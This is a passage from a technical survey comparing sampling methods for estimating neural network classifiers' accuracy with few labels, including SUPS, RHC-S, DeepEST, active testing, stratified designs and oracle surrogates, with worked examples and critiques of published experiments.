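| Half as in SUPS, half with all inputs equally likely | 18.9 | 1.5 points |

SUPS finds almost seven times as many mispredictions as random sampling, but its estimate is no more precise, even with a perfect auxiliary variable. This is true in general. The variance of a single draw is

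(1/N²) × (z₁/π₁ + … + z_N/π_N) − φ_N².

With random sampling, the first term is φ_N. If π_i is proportional to e_i, the failure probability of input i, then π_i = e_i/(Nφ_N), and input i adds z_iφ_N/(Ne_i) to the first term. Since z_i has mean e_i, each input adds φ_N/N on average, so the first term averages φ_N, the same as with random sampling.

The variance is lowest when π_i is proportional to √e_i. SUPS goes too far because it draws so few high-confidence inputs that the rare mispredictions among them get very large weights. For their self-normalised estimator, Sawade and colleagues derive a similar rule,

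π_i proportional to √((1 − 2φ)(1 − C_i) + φ²),

where C_i is the confidence and φ a guess at the failure rate, which they take from the network's own probabilities. Because of the φ², even an input with a confidence of 100 percent has some chance of selection.

The Rao–Hartley–Cochran version of the design (RHC-S) never draws an input twice. Testers divide the dataset at random into n groups of equal size and draw one input from each, with probabilities proportional to χ within the group. With 10,000 images and 200 labels, each group contains 50 images. If q_r is the sum of the π_i in group r, and z_r and π_r belong to the input drawn from it, the estimate is

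φ̂ = (1/N) × (z₁q₁/π₁ + … + z_nq_n/π_n).

The draw from group r had probability π_r/q_r, so each term is an unbiased estimate of the number of mispredictions in its group. The variance is (N − n)/(N − 1) times that of SUPS, or 2 percent lower in this case.

Two-stage unequal probability sampling (2-UPS) first clusters the inputs into ten groups by their value of χ. Each draw picks a group g with probability ψ_g, proportional to the sum of χ in the group, and then picks one of the group's N_g inputs at random. An input in group g therefore has probability ψ_g/N_g of being picked on each draw, and a misprediction adds N_g/(nNψ_g) to the estimated failure rate.

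Guerriero and colleagues found in *DeepSample* that 2-UPS estimates jumped whenever the sample included a misprediction with a misleading auxiliary value, such as high confidence. On one digit network, 2-UPS had a median error similar to that of the other seven methods they compared, but a few very wrong estimates gave it by far the largest RMSE.

### The effect of a confident misprediction

Any design that favours low-confidence inputs can produce such jumps. Suppose the operational dataset contains 10,000 images, testers draw 200, and the network is so sure of one wrong output that the image's selection probability is 0.000002. This is a fiftieth of its probability under random sampling. If the image comes up, it adds

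1 / (200 × 10,000 × 0.000002) = 0.25

to the estimated failure rate, or 25 percentage points. This happens in about one sample in 2,500. Averaged over all samples, the image adds 0.01 points, which is the correct share for one image in 10,000, so the estimator is still unbiased.

Suppose 100 such images make up one percentage point of the true failure rate. About 96 percent of samples will contain none of them and leave that point out of the estimate. Nearly all the others will contain one and overstate the images' contribution by 24 points. These images alone give the estimate a standard error of 5 points, compared with 0.7 under random sampling. As in stratified sampling, a sample without confident mispredictions looks precise, so the testers usually have no warning that the standard error is this large.

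Self-normalising keeps the estimate below 100 percent but does not prevent the jump. The image has a weight of 50, so if the other 199 weights add up to 150, it still accounts for a quarter of the total.

Sawade and colleagues' experiments show how much their method depends on the quality of the confidence values. They trained a spam filter on older emails and tested it on newer ones, where it was wrong on 2.45 percent. Labeling 70 emails chosen by their method gave about as accurate an estimate as labeling 200 random ones. They also tried naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose probabilities tend to be far too extreme. It misclassified several inputs with high confidence. Their method rarely selected those inputs, and random sampling gave better estimates.

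The usual remedy is to mix in uniform draws. If testers make each draw uniformly from the whole dataset with probability α, and by the weighted design otherwise, every input has a probability of at least α/N on each draw. A single misprediction can then add at most 1/(αn) to the estimate. With 200 draws and α = 0.2, that is 2.5 percentage points instead of 25.

Mixing also limits the damage from a useless auxiliary variable. The first term of the variance is at most φ_N/α, so testers need at most about five times as many labels as with random sampling if α is 0.2, and about twice as many if it is 0.5. In the table above, making half of the draws uniform improved the estimate, and the sample still contained almost four times as many mispredictions as a random one. Half seems sensible for the hospital, which does not know how well its network's confidence predicts errors on local patients.

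Leaving out the confident inputs is worse than giving them small sampling probabilities. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the estimated misprediction rate is then too low by the number of mispredictions among the excluded inputs divided by N, however many labels testers collect.

### DeepEST

DeepEST, the method that Guerriero and colleagues presented in 2021, has uniform draws built in. It works as follows:

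1. Draw the first input at random and label it.
2. Treat an input as suspicious if its auxiliary variable passes a threshold, such as a confidence below 0.7. A suspicious input i has a positive weight w_ij from each labelled input j. For all other inputs, the weights are zero.
3. With probability r = 0.8, draw the next input in proportion to W_i, the sum of its weights from the inputs labelled so far. Otherwise, draw it at random from all unlabelled inputs.
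4. Label it, compute an estimate, and repeat from step 3 until the label budget runs out.

At step k, with k − 1 inputs already labelled, the probability of drawing input i is

q_{k,i} = 0.8 × W_i/ΣW_h + 0.2/(N − k + 1),

where the sum covers the unlabelled inputs. If F is the number of mispredictions found before this step, the estimated failure rate is

φ̂_k = (1/N) × (F + z_i/q_{k,i}).

The expected value of z_i/q_{k,i} is the number of mispredictions still unlabelled, so together with F it gives the total for the whole dataset. The final estimate averages all the steps:

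θ̂ = 1 − (1/n) × (z₁ + φ̂₂ + … + φ̂_n).

For example, suppose testers have labelled 100 of 10,000 images and found 30 mispredictions, and 400 suspicious images with equal weights remain. Each of these has a probability of about 0.00202 of being chosen next. If one is chosen, φ̂_k is (30 + 495)/10,000, or 5.25 percent, if the network got it wrong, and 0.3 percent if the network got it right. A misprediction outside the suspicious group has a probability of about 0.00002, which makes φ̂_k an impossible 495 percent. Averaging over 200 steps reduces its effect to about 2.5 percentage points.

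The weights in DeepEST's formula depend only on the auxiliary variables, not the labels, so finding a misprediction does not change which inputs the method selects next. As with CES, the hospital could therefore choose all 200 scans before diagnosing any of them. Guerriero and colleagues describe DeepEST as adaptive, but that term is for methods that search more intensively near the rare cases they have already found.

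They tested DeepEST on five combinations of network and dataset, each with 10,000 images, and drew 200 images 30 times with each method. One version used confidence as the auxiliary variable. Another used the product of confidence and 1 minus the rescaled surprise measure DSA. The average numbers of mispredictions were:

| Network and images | Accuracy | Random sampling | CES | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, product |
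|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.05% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 44.6 | 11.9 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.68% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 65.1 | 24.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.59% | 12.6 | 13.0 | 85.0 | 24.9 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.66% | 37.9 | 33.8 | 106.1 | 70.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 70.48% | 57.3 | 55.8 | 131.2 | 108.7 |

The accuracy estimates were less uniformly good. The next table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that of random sampling, so a value of 2 means that testers would need about twice as many labels for the same precision:

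| Network and images | CES | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.40 | 1.58 | 0.06 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.10 | 7.24 | 1.97 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 1.20 | 3.34 | 1.45 |

With only 30 repetitions, chance can easily make one method's squared error twice another's, so ratios between about 0.5 and 2 are weak evidence of a difference. Ratios outside this range favour the product on three networks and are strongly unfavourable to confidence on the two VGG-16 networks. The version that finds the most mispredictions is therefore not the one to use for estimating accuracy.

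The uniform draws explain much of this pattern. Only these draws, 20 percent of the total, can find mispredictions outside the suspicious group, so each such misprediction has a weight of about 5. If the suspicious group is small, DeepEST is more precise than random sampling only when fewer than about a fifth of all mispredictions lie outside it. With confidence as the auxiliary variable, DeepEST found 65 of LeNet-5's 132 mispredictions, and this number hardly varied over the 30 samples. The method had probably labelled nearly every suspicious image each time, which would mean that about half of the mispredictions had a confidence of 0.7 or more. The product is never higher than the confidence, so using it with the same threshold of 0.7 makes the search less efficient but the estimate better, because more images count as suspicious and fewer mispredictions remain outside the group.

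Guerriero and colleagues also varied the label budget for the most and least accurate networks. For ConvNet5, the product version had its largest advantage with the fewest labels. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, random sampling and CES gave better estimates with 50 and 100 labels. From 200 labels up, the error of CES began to grow, while random sampling and DeepEST continued to do well. Almost 30 percent of VGG-16's outputs were wrong, so there was little need to search for mispredictions, and many of the wrong outputs had high confidence, which made searching for them unreliable.

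### Active testing

Machine-learning researchers separately developed nearly the same method from work on active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples that people should label for training. One of Farquhar and colleagues' estimators has the same form as DeepEST's. They noticed that it gives earlier labels more weight than later ones for no good reason. For example, when 100 inputs are drawn uniformly from a dataset of 300, the first label has a weight of 1.33 and the last 0.67.

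Their improved version, LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), removes this imbalance:

φ̂ = (1/n) × (v₁z₁ + … + v_nz_n), with

v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1].

Here q_m is the probability that testers chose the m-th input from those still unlabelled. Every weight is 1 if all choices are uniform or if testers label the whole dataset, and in the second case the estimate is exact. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, this estimator's variance is no higher than that of their first estimator. For 200 labels drawn uniformly from 10,000 images, the weights without the correction would range only from 1.02 to 0.98, so DeepEST would gain little from it.

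LURE remains unbiased even if testers use the labels they already have to decide what to label next, because its weights come from the selection probabilities at each step, which are known before the new label is. In stratified sampling, by contrast, using earlier results to decide how many labels each stratum gets can bias the estimate.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, made use of this freedom. They train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct labels, and choose each input with a probability proportional to

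1 − p_s(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the label from the network under test and p_s is the surrogate's probability for it. An input is suspicious when the surrogate disagrees with the network, so the method can catch mistakes about which the network itself has no doubts. Testers can retrain the surrogate as labels come in. For protection against bad surrogates, Kossen and colleagues never let an input's probability fall below 0.2 times its uniform value.

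The surrogate does not have to be better than the network. In one experiment, a network was trained on just 250 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Choosing inputs by the network's own entropy gave worse estimates than random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler model, worked best of the surrogates tested, apparently because it made different mistakes from the network.

For networks trained on full datasets, the surrogates were groups of similar networks, and samples were drawn from test sets of 1,000 images. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Most of these experiments estimated the average cross-entropy loss, which penalises low confidence in the correct label even when the prediction is right, but the savings were similar for accuracy on CIFAR-10.

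These savings refer to the median squared error, which a few very bad estimates hardly affect. Weighted estimators can have a good median and a terrible RMSE, as 2-UPS did. The hospital gets only one estimate, so it should also care about the risk of a very bad one. It would also have trouble building such a surrogate, because the supplier keeps the training data secret. It could train one on its own labelled scans, but it would have few of them at first.

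Later results are less favourable. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. Random sampling had a lower median error than LURE on both datasets. They suggest that the surrogate predicted the network's losses poorly, so the weights added more error than they removed.

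Their own method adds labels from a strong existing model, which can process every input cheaply. Let z̃_m be 1 if the network disagrees with that model on the m-th chosen input, and φ̃ the share of such disagreements in the whole dataset. For right and wrong outputs, the estimate is

φ̂ = (1/n) × Σ v_m × [z_m − λ(z̃_m − φ̃)].

If a sample contains too many difficult inputs, z̃_m will usually be above φ̃ as well, and the subtraction cancels part of the error. The subtracted term averages zero over repeated samples, so for a fixed λ the estimate stays unbiased even if the extra labels are poor. With the best λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weighted averages of the true and the substitute outcomes. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the number of labels needed by 64 percent. Testers should also choose inputs differently, favouring those where the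 bracket is likely to be far from zero. On the two image datasets, this method had a lower median error than LURE and random sampling, except that with λ = 1 it only equalled random sampling on Tiny-ImageNet.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) proposes using the surrogate to predict the loss on every input and averaging the predictions, rather than weighting the observed outcomes. In Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' experiments, this sometimes gave the best estimates when there were very few labels, but any systematic error in the surrogate biases the estimate. Two later papers apply active testing to language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed to choose inputs, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) distributes the labels by an approximation to Neyman's rule.

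### When to stop looking for mispredictions

Some testers only want mispredictions for retraining, not an accuracy estimate. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, ask how many labels are worth paying for in that case. If a label costs c and finding a misprediction is worth v, another label is worth buying as long as the probability that the model mispredicts the next input is above c/v. If a label costs 1 dollar and finding a misprediction is worth 20 dollars, that threshold is 5 percent.

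AdaStop sorts the inputs by DeepGini score and labels them from the highest score down. It estimates the current probability of a misprediction from the last 20 labels and stops when this falls below the limit. For a network with 1,196 mispredictions among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it stopped after 2,348 labels and had found 945 mispredictions, or 79 percent. Across several networks and datasets, it found 65 to 84 percent of the mispredictions by labeling 9 to 31 percent of the inputs.

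The stopping rule ends testing when the share of mispredictions among the last 20 labeled outputs falls below 5 percent. That share is always a multiple of 5 percent, so all 20 outputs must be correct. This is why Shen and colleagues found the same stopping point for every limit from 1 to 5 percent, although they attributed it to sharp drops in the misprediction rate. Twenty correct outputs in a row have a 12 percent probability even when one output in ten is still wrong, so the rule can easily stop too soon. On the same network, waiting for 50 correct outputs in a row found 90 percent of the mispredictions and raised the net value from 16,552 to 18,272.

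AdaStop's labels alone are not enough to estimate accuracy. The network mispredicted about 40 percent of the labelled images, compared with 12 percent of the whole dataset, and weights cannot correct for this because images further down the list could not have been selected. The labelled images include 945 errors, so the network's accuracy on all 10,000 images is at most 90.55 percent. To estimate the accuracy, testers could label a random sample of the other 7,652 images and treat the two parts as strata. With 200 more labels, the standard error would be about one percentage point.

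## How the sampling methods compare in experiments

*DeepSample* contains the first broad comparison of these methods. Guerriero and colleagues tested eight of them: simple random sampling, CES, DeepEST, SUPS, RHC-S, 2-UPS, gradient-based sampling, and stratified sampling with Neyman allocation. They used eleven networks: three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two that predict steering angles. The label budgets were 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. They drew 30 samples for each combination of network, budget, method and auxiliary variable, for a total of 33,000.

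The nine classifiers were trained from scratch so that a large part of each image collection remained unseen. The MNIST networks, for example, were trained on only 7,000 images, and another 60,500 formed the operational dataset. With less training data, the networks were less accurate than usual. Their accuracy was 90 to 95 percent on MNIST, 65 to 79 percent on CIFAR-10 and 57 to 66 percent on CIFAR-100, so mispredictions were much more common than in most of the 2021 experiments with DeepEST.

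Most methods estimated accuracy about equally well, but DeepEST and 2-UPS were clearly worse on all three image collections. For one steering network, with surprise (LSA) as the auxiliary variable, the median-based error was 4.2 percent for 2-UPS and 3.2 percent for DeepEST, compared with 0.4 percent for stratified sampling.

The methods differed far more in how many mispredictions they found. With confidence as the auxiliary variable, 200 labels revealed on average:

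| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Gradient-based sampling | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| Stratified sampling, Neyman allocation | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| SUPS | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| RHC-S | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| 2-UPS | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

On MNIST, SUPS found almost five times as many mispredictions as random sampling, and its accuracy estimates were not detectably worse. Theory predicts the same for a good auxiliary variable. On CIFAR-100, where mispredictions are common, SUPS found less than twice as many as random sampling.

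The best auxiliary variable depended on whether the goal was to find mispredictions or to estimate accuracy. For the classifiers, sampling with confidence found the most mispredictions in 243 of 270 combinations of network, budget and method. Confidence gave the lowest RMSE in only 73 combinations, fewer than the 90 expected if the three variables were equally good, while the surprise measure DSA gave the lowest in 112. With DSA, however, SUPS found only 24.7 mispredictions on MNIST.

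### How much the rankings mean

Guerriero and colleagues also counted how often each method ranked in the top three. In 24 comparisons of accuracy estimates, stratified sampling did so 22 times and random sampling 12 times. In 24 comparisons of how well the methods balanced a good estimate against finding many mispredictions, SUPS ranked in the top three 23 times and RHC-S 22 times.

These counts are weaker evidence than they appear because the 24 comparisons are the same runs broken down by task, budget, dataset and auxiliary variable, each with two measures of error. A method that was lucky in one breakdown was probably lucky in the others. A place in the top three also doesn't show how large the difference between methods was. According to the text, CES never reached the top three for accuracy, but it is first by RMSE in the rankings for the steering networks.

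The finding that most methods were equally good needs similar caution. If one method needed only half as many labels as another, a comparison of 30 runs each would have at most a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The tests also compared ranks, so they did not detect the few very inaccurate estimates that 2-UPS produced on one digit network. The experiment therefore rules out large differences in typical error between most of the methods, but not differences that would matter when labels are expensive, such as when each one requires a biopsy.

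Random sampling also had the advantage that its RMSE was lowest at 800 labels for all eleven networks, as expected. On CIFAR-100, the RMSE of SUPS with confidence was lowest at 400 labels for two of the three networks, and for one network it was higher at 800 labels than at 50. If the errors are roughly normal, chance is unlikely to explain this increase, because sixteen times as many labels should cut the error to a quarter. A few confident mispredictions with very large weights could explain it.

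### The replication on program code

Asgari and colleagues repeated much of the comparison with 17 language models that other developers had fine-tuned to classify program code. Three of the models detect whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing (clone detection), and their dataset contains 415,416 items. Five detect whether a piece of C code has a security vulnerability, using a dataset of 2,732 items. Nine detect technical debt, which here means maintenance problems that programmers have admitted to in their own code, using a dataset of 1,255 items.

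The replication combined twelve selection methods with seven auxiliary variables, used random sampling as the baseline, and repeated everything 30 times per model at the same five budgets. It left out CES, which does not use an auxiliary variable. Six of the methods came from the survey sampling literature, and apparently nobody had tried them on neural networks before.

With confidence as the auxiliary variable and 200 labels, the RMSE in percentage points was:

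| Method | Clone detection | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| KCenterHT | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| D²Strat | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Gradient-based sampling | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| SUPS | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Stratified sampling, Neyman allocation | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DeepEST | 5.6 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| 2-UPS | 7.7 | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| RHC-S | 9.1 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

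Several of the earlier methods did not beat random sampling. KCenterHT and D²Strat, which are both forms of stratified sampling from the survey literature, were the most accurate over all tasks, budgets and variables.

They differ from the older stratified methods in how they form the strata. Both first convert the auxiliary variable into a risk score for each input and choose some inputs as centres. KCenterHT repeatedly picks the input whose score is farthest from its nearest existing centre. For example, if five inputs have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90, and the first centre is 0.02, the second is 0.90 and the third is 0.40. Each input joins the stratum of its nearest centre, so the strata are {0.02, 0.05, 0.10}, {0.40} and {0.90}. In a large dataset with scores throughout the range from 0 to 1, if the first centre is 0, the next is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.75. KCenterHT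 therefore divides the range of scores into intervals of roughly similar width, even if some contain few inputs.

D²Strat chooses its centres at random, with probabilities proportional to the squared distance from the nearest existing centre. After choosing 0.02, it would pick 0.90 with 84 percent probability, 0.40 with 16 percent, and either of the other two inputs with less than 1 percent in total. In a real dataset, thousands of inputs may have low scores, and together they can still have a reasonable chance of supplying a centre, so D²Strat's centres depend more on where most of the inputs are.

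KCenterHT and D²Strat found almost exactly as many mispredictions as random sampling. In the technical debt task with confidence, KCenterHT found 80.2, D²Strat 79.6 and random sampling 79.8. This suggests that both methods divided the labels among the strata roughly in proportion to stratum size.

This would explain why the two methods are dependable, since proportional allocation is safe even with a useless auxiliary variable. The older stratified method uses Neyman allocation, and its results depended heavily on that variable. A tester without labels cannot know in advance which variable will work. In clone detection, the method's error was 4.7 points with confidence but 1.9 with DSA, as good as KCenterHT's best. In the technical debt task, it was 2.2 points with DSA and 7.4 with LSA.

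### From RMSE to labels saved

An RMSE is easier to judge as a number of labels. For an unbiased method, the squared error is inversely proportional to n, so a method with RMSE r₁ needs

(r₁/r₀)²

times as many labels as random sampling with RMSE r₀ to reach the same precision. In clone detection with confidence, KCenterHT had an RMSE of 0.019 and random sampling 0.025. The squared ratio is 0.58, so KCenterHT needs about 116 labels where random sampling needs 200, a saving of 42 percent. In vulnerability detection, 0.031 against 0.034 gives 0.83, or a saving of 17 percent.

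| Task | Random sampling | KCenterHT, best variable | Labels saved | KCenterHT, average of seven variables | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 2.5 points | 1.9 (confidence) | 42% | 2.1 | 29% |
| Technical debt | 3.4 points | 2.1 (DSA) | 62% | 2.7 | 37% |
| Vulnerabilities | 3.4 points | 2.8 (entropy) | 32% | 3.1 | 17% |

The averages are a better guide than the best of the seven variables, because the best result, picked afterwards, is partly due to luck. The savings are also uncertain, with only 30 runs per model. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95 percent interval for the 42 percent saving in clone detection runs from about 10 to 60 percent. For vulnerability detection with confidence as the variable, the interval runs from a saving of 40 percent to a loss of 15 percent. The 62 percent saving for technical debt is much less uncertain, because it draws on nine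 models.

Random sampling may also have been at a slight disadvantage. Asgari and colleagues list it as sampling with replacement, although a formula in their discussion assumes sampling without replacement. The observed errors fit sampling with replacement better. For technical debt, the theoretical error is 3.3 points with replacement and 3.1 without. Sampling without replacement reduces the variance by 16 percent in the technical debt task and 7 percent in vulnerability detection, so a good part of the 17 percent saving in vulnerability detection may not come from stratification.

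Even a saving of 17 percent would spare the hospital 34 of 200 biopsies. Running the network on all the scans to compute the auxiliary variable takes little time. In the replication, computing all seven variables, including running the models, took about two and a half minutes per 1,000 items for a typical model.

### The disagreement over RHC-S

The two studies contradict each other about RHC-S. In the 2024 study, it was one of the two best compromises between estimating accuracy and finding mispredictions. In the 2026 study, its RMSE was about three and a half times that of random sampling on each task with confidence, so testers would need about 12 times as many labels to match random sampling's RMSE.

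Asgari and colleagues report that RHC-S did badly but do not explain why. The choice of auxiliary variable is an unlikely cause, because RHC-S did badly with all seven, including the three used for the classifiers in 2024. The change from images to code is also an unlikely cause. With more than 400,000 code pairs in clone detection, RHC-S should have almost the same variance as SUPS, but its reported variance was about 12 times as high.

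The numbers of mispredictions found suggest that the studies implemented RHC-S differently. SUPS and RHC-S should find nearly the same number in a large dataset, and in the 2024 study they did. In the replication's clone detection task, with confidence as the variable, SUPS found 44.5 and RHC-S found 83.4. In the technical debt task, RHC-S was within 0.4 of DeepEST with all seven variables and found more than SUPS with six of them. The replication paper describes RHC-S only as weighted drawing without replacement and does not mention the random groups on which the original method depends.

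A missing correction for the selection probabilities would not by itself explain the errors. In clone detection, random sampling found 40.6 mispredictions in 200 labels. Dividing 83.4 mispredictions by 200 without a correction would overestimate the misprediction rate by more than 20 points on average, but the RMSE was 9.1. The code may have selected inputs with one set of probabilities and weighted them with another, but the cause is not established.

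The same doubt also applies to pivotal sampling and systematic sampling in the replication. Both draw a sample with given inclusion probabilities, so with the same probabilities they should find the same number of mispredictions on average. But in clone detection with DSA, pivotal sampling found 22.0 and systematic sampling found 57.5. Pivotal sampling's errors of 14 to 28 points in the runs that used confidence are therefore weak evidence against that method too. The results for KCenterHT are easier to believe because they are modest and agree with the theory of stratification. Testers who want RHC-S for the mispredictions it finds can use SUPS instead and lose almost nothing when the dataset is large.

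### Comparisons that leave out the weights

A third comparison appears to favour random sampling. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 selection methods on images, film reviews, Android apps and steering. For classification, random sampling had the lowest average error, 1.97 points, compared with 22.68 for DeepEST.

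Zhang and colleagues computed every estimate as the plain accuracy on the selected inputs, without the weights that DeepEST relies on, so the error they report for DeepEST is not the error of DeepEST's own estimate. Their results for one digit network confirm this. The network's true failure rate was 5.1 percent, but DeepEST found 38 mispredictions in an average of 125 labels, or 30.4 percent. The difference is 25.3 points, close to the reported error of 25.6.

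The comparison is fairer to CES, which uses a plain average by design. On the steering tasks, CES had an average error of 10.0 points and random sampling 1.6. This conflicts with the gains Li and colleagues reported for driving images in 2019 and with CES's first place in *DeepSample*. Much of the gap comes from a single dataset, in which half of the images were adversarial and CES was off by 40 points. But CES also did worse than random sampling on all four networks with the original images. The misprediction counts for classification, averaged over four budgets, are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests that each method had just one run per budget. The small differences in the study are therefore mostly noise, including random sampling's lead over two methods that select varied inputs, which had errors of 2.16 and 2.19 points.

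Testers who did not set the selection probabilities cannot always work out suitable weights afterwards. In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026), researchers selected recordings by several rules, then tried to correct the accuracy estimates using weights estimated by comparing the selected recordings with the whole dataset. Over 500 runs, the estimates from random sampling averaged close to the true accuracy, while those from targeted selection were biased. When the researchers selected the recordings the classifier was least certain about, one of the three ways of estimating weights removed none of the bias.

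### Errors that RMSE hides

The squared RMSE is the sum of two parts:

RMSE² = bias² + variance.

The conversion into labels works only if the bias is negligible, because more labels reduce the variance but may leave the bias unchanged. For example, a method with a bias of 4 points and a standard deviation of 2 points has an RMSE of 4.5 points. If the bias stayed the same, four times as many labels would halve the standard deviation but lower the RMSE only to 4.1 points.

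*Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) gives an example with a text classifier that is right 69.5 percent of the time. The RMSE of active testing stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 points from 10 to 100 labels. Over that range the estimates scattered less and less, but from 60 labels on they were too high on average. Random sampling would have an RMSE of about 15 points with 10 labels and 4.6 with 100, so active testing still had the lower error. If the error of active testing stayed at 3.5 points, random sampling would match it at about 170 labels.

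Zhu and colleagues propose a different criterion, which a method meets if its average estimate over many runs can be shown to be within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy. A precise method with a tiny bias can therefore pass, but, as with unbiasedness, any single estimate may still be far from the true accuracy. Testers would learn more from seeing bias and standard deviation reported separately than from either criterion.

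### Held-out data and unchecked intervals

All these studies can compute errors only because every input in their benchmarks already has a label. Such benchmarks exist where labels are easy to obtain or someone has already collected them, which is rarely the case when operational testing is needed.

The "operational" data are usually held-out parts of the collection that also supplied the training data. Guerriero and colleagues split each image collection this way, and Asgari and colleagues used the test portions of their benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on selecting tests and found that 23 worked mainly with original test data, two with naturally occurring changes in the inputs, and none with changes in how common each class is.

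Experiments on held-out data probably make methods that depend on auxiliary variables, such as the network's confidence, look better than they would in operation. Confidence is most informative on inputs like the network's training data. At a hospital with different scanners, the network may be confidently wrong more often, which can ruin the estimates from SUPS or from stratified sampling with Neyman allocation. Random sampling does not have this weakness. When Zhang and colleagues mixed changed inputs into the data, the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same, but they did not test SUPS or stratified sampling.

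Some of the models are also too inaccurate for a buyer to consider testing. One of the vulnerability detectors in the replication was right on only 46 percent of the items in a task with two possible answers, so reversing all its outputs would have made it more accurate. We can learn little from such models about the rare mispredictions of a network good enough to use.

The most serious gap is that few studies of neural network testing check whether the intervals calculated from a sample contain the true accuracy as often as they should. Guerriero and colleagues and Asgari and colleagues both report RMSE, which researchers can calculate because they know the true accuracy and can repeat the sampling. A hospital has only one sample and must calculate its margin of error from that. The risk that intervals exclude the true accuracy too often is greatest for weighted and stratified designs, because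 their samples can easily miss the inputs that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

Checking the intervals' coverage, or how often they contain the true accuracy, would take only computing time, since the labels already exist. Thirty runs are too few for this. If a method's intervals had only 85 percent coverage, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least 27 of 30 contained the true accuracy, so they could easily be mistaken for 95 percent intervals. With 10,000 runs, researchers could measure the coverage to within half a percentage point.

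## Estimating accuracy with automatic labels or none

All the sampling methods above need people to decide whether the sampled outputs are correct. Software testers call anything that can make this decision an oracle, and the lack of a practical one the oracle problem. A payroll program has an oracle, because a clerk can work out the correct salary by hand. When the hospital's network classifies a scan as benign, nobody knows at that moment whether it is right. A biopsy may provide the answer weeks later, or the answer may never come.

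Researchers have responded by building automatic judges of individual outputs, estimating accuracy from the network's outputs alone, and using a few human labels to correct many automatic ones.

### An oracle surrogate

Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, present ICOS, a program that marks each output of an image classifier as a pass or a fail. It checks rules that a correct output should not break, and these come from three places:

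- Experts write rules about the source of the inputs. For example, an image from a camera pointed at a garden should never get the label "airplane".
- A decision-tree algorithm extracts rules from the labelled training images, such as which pixels are dark and which are light in a 1. ICOS keeps only rules that cover enough images and are right at least 99 percent of the time.
- A random forest learns from labelled validation images which patterns of output probabilities go with correct answers.

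A single broken rule makes the output a fail, and the share of passes is the accuracy estimate.

Guerriero and colleagues tested ICOS on twelve networks, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes of ImageNet. They compared it with a majority vote among three networks and with SelfChecker, which raises an alarm when a network's inner layers are inconsistent with its final output. The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 network with about 70 percent accuracy. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

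| Judge | Mispredictions flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Resulting accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICOS | 61% | 22% | 66% |
| SelfChecker | 83% | 35% | 51% |
| Majority vote | 36% | 4% | 86% |

ICOS comes closest even though it misses 39 percent of the mispredictions, because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Let q₁ be the share of correct outputs that a judge passes and q₀ the share of mispredictions that it fails. The expected share of passes is

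p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

With the ICOS rates in the table, the estimate would be 74 percent for a network with 90 percent accuracy and 58 percent for one with 50 percent accuracy, so a 40-point drop in accuracy would appear as a 16-point drop. How well the mistakes cancel therefore depends on the accuracy that testers are trying to estimate.

The experts' rules also helped ICOS a lot. In the MNIST experiments, Guerriero and colleagues assumed that users enter digits through three forms, one for 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9, one for 1, 4 and 7, and one for 2 and 5, so the choice of form narrows the correct answer to one group. ICOS caught 76 to 78 percent of the mispredictions on MNIST, but the two automatic kinds of rule caught only 13 percent. In the hospital case there are only two classes, so a rule that excluded one would determine the diagnosis.

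### Calling people in when the estimate drops

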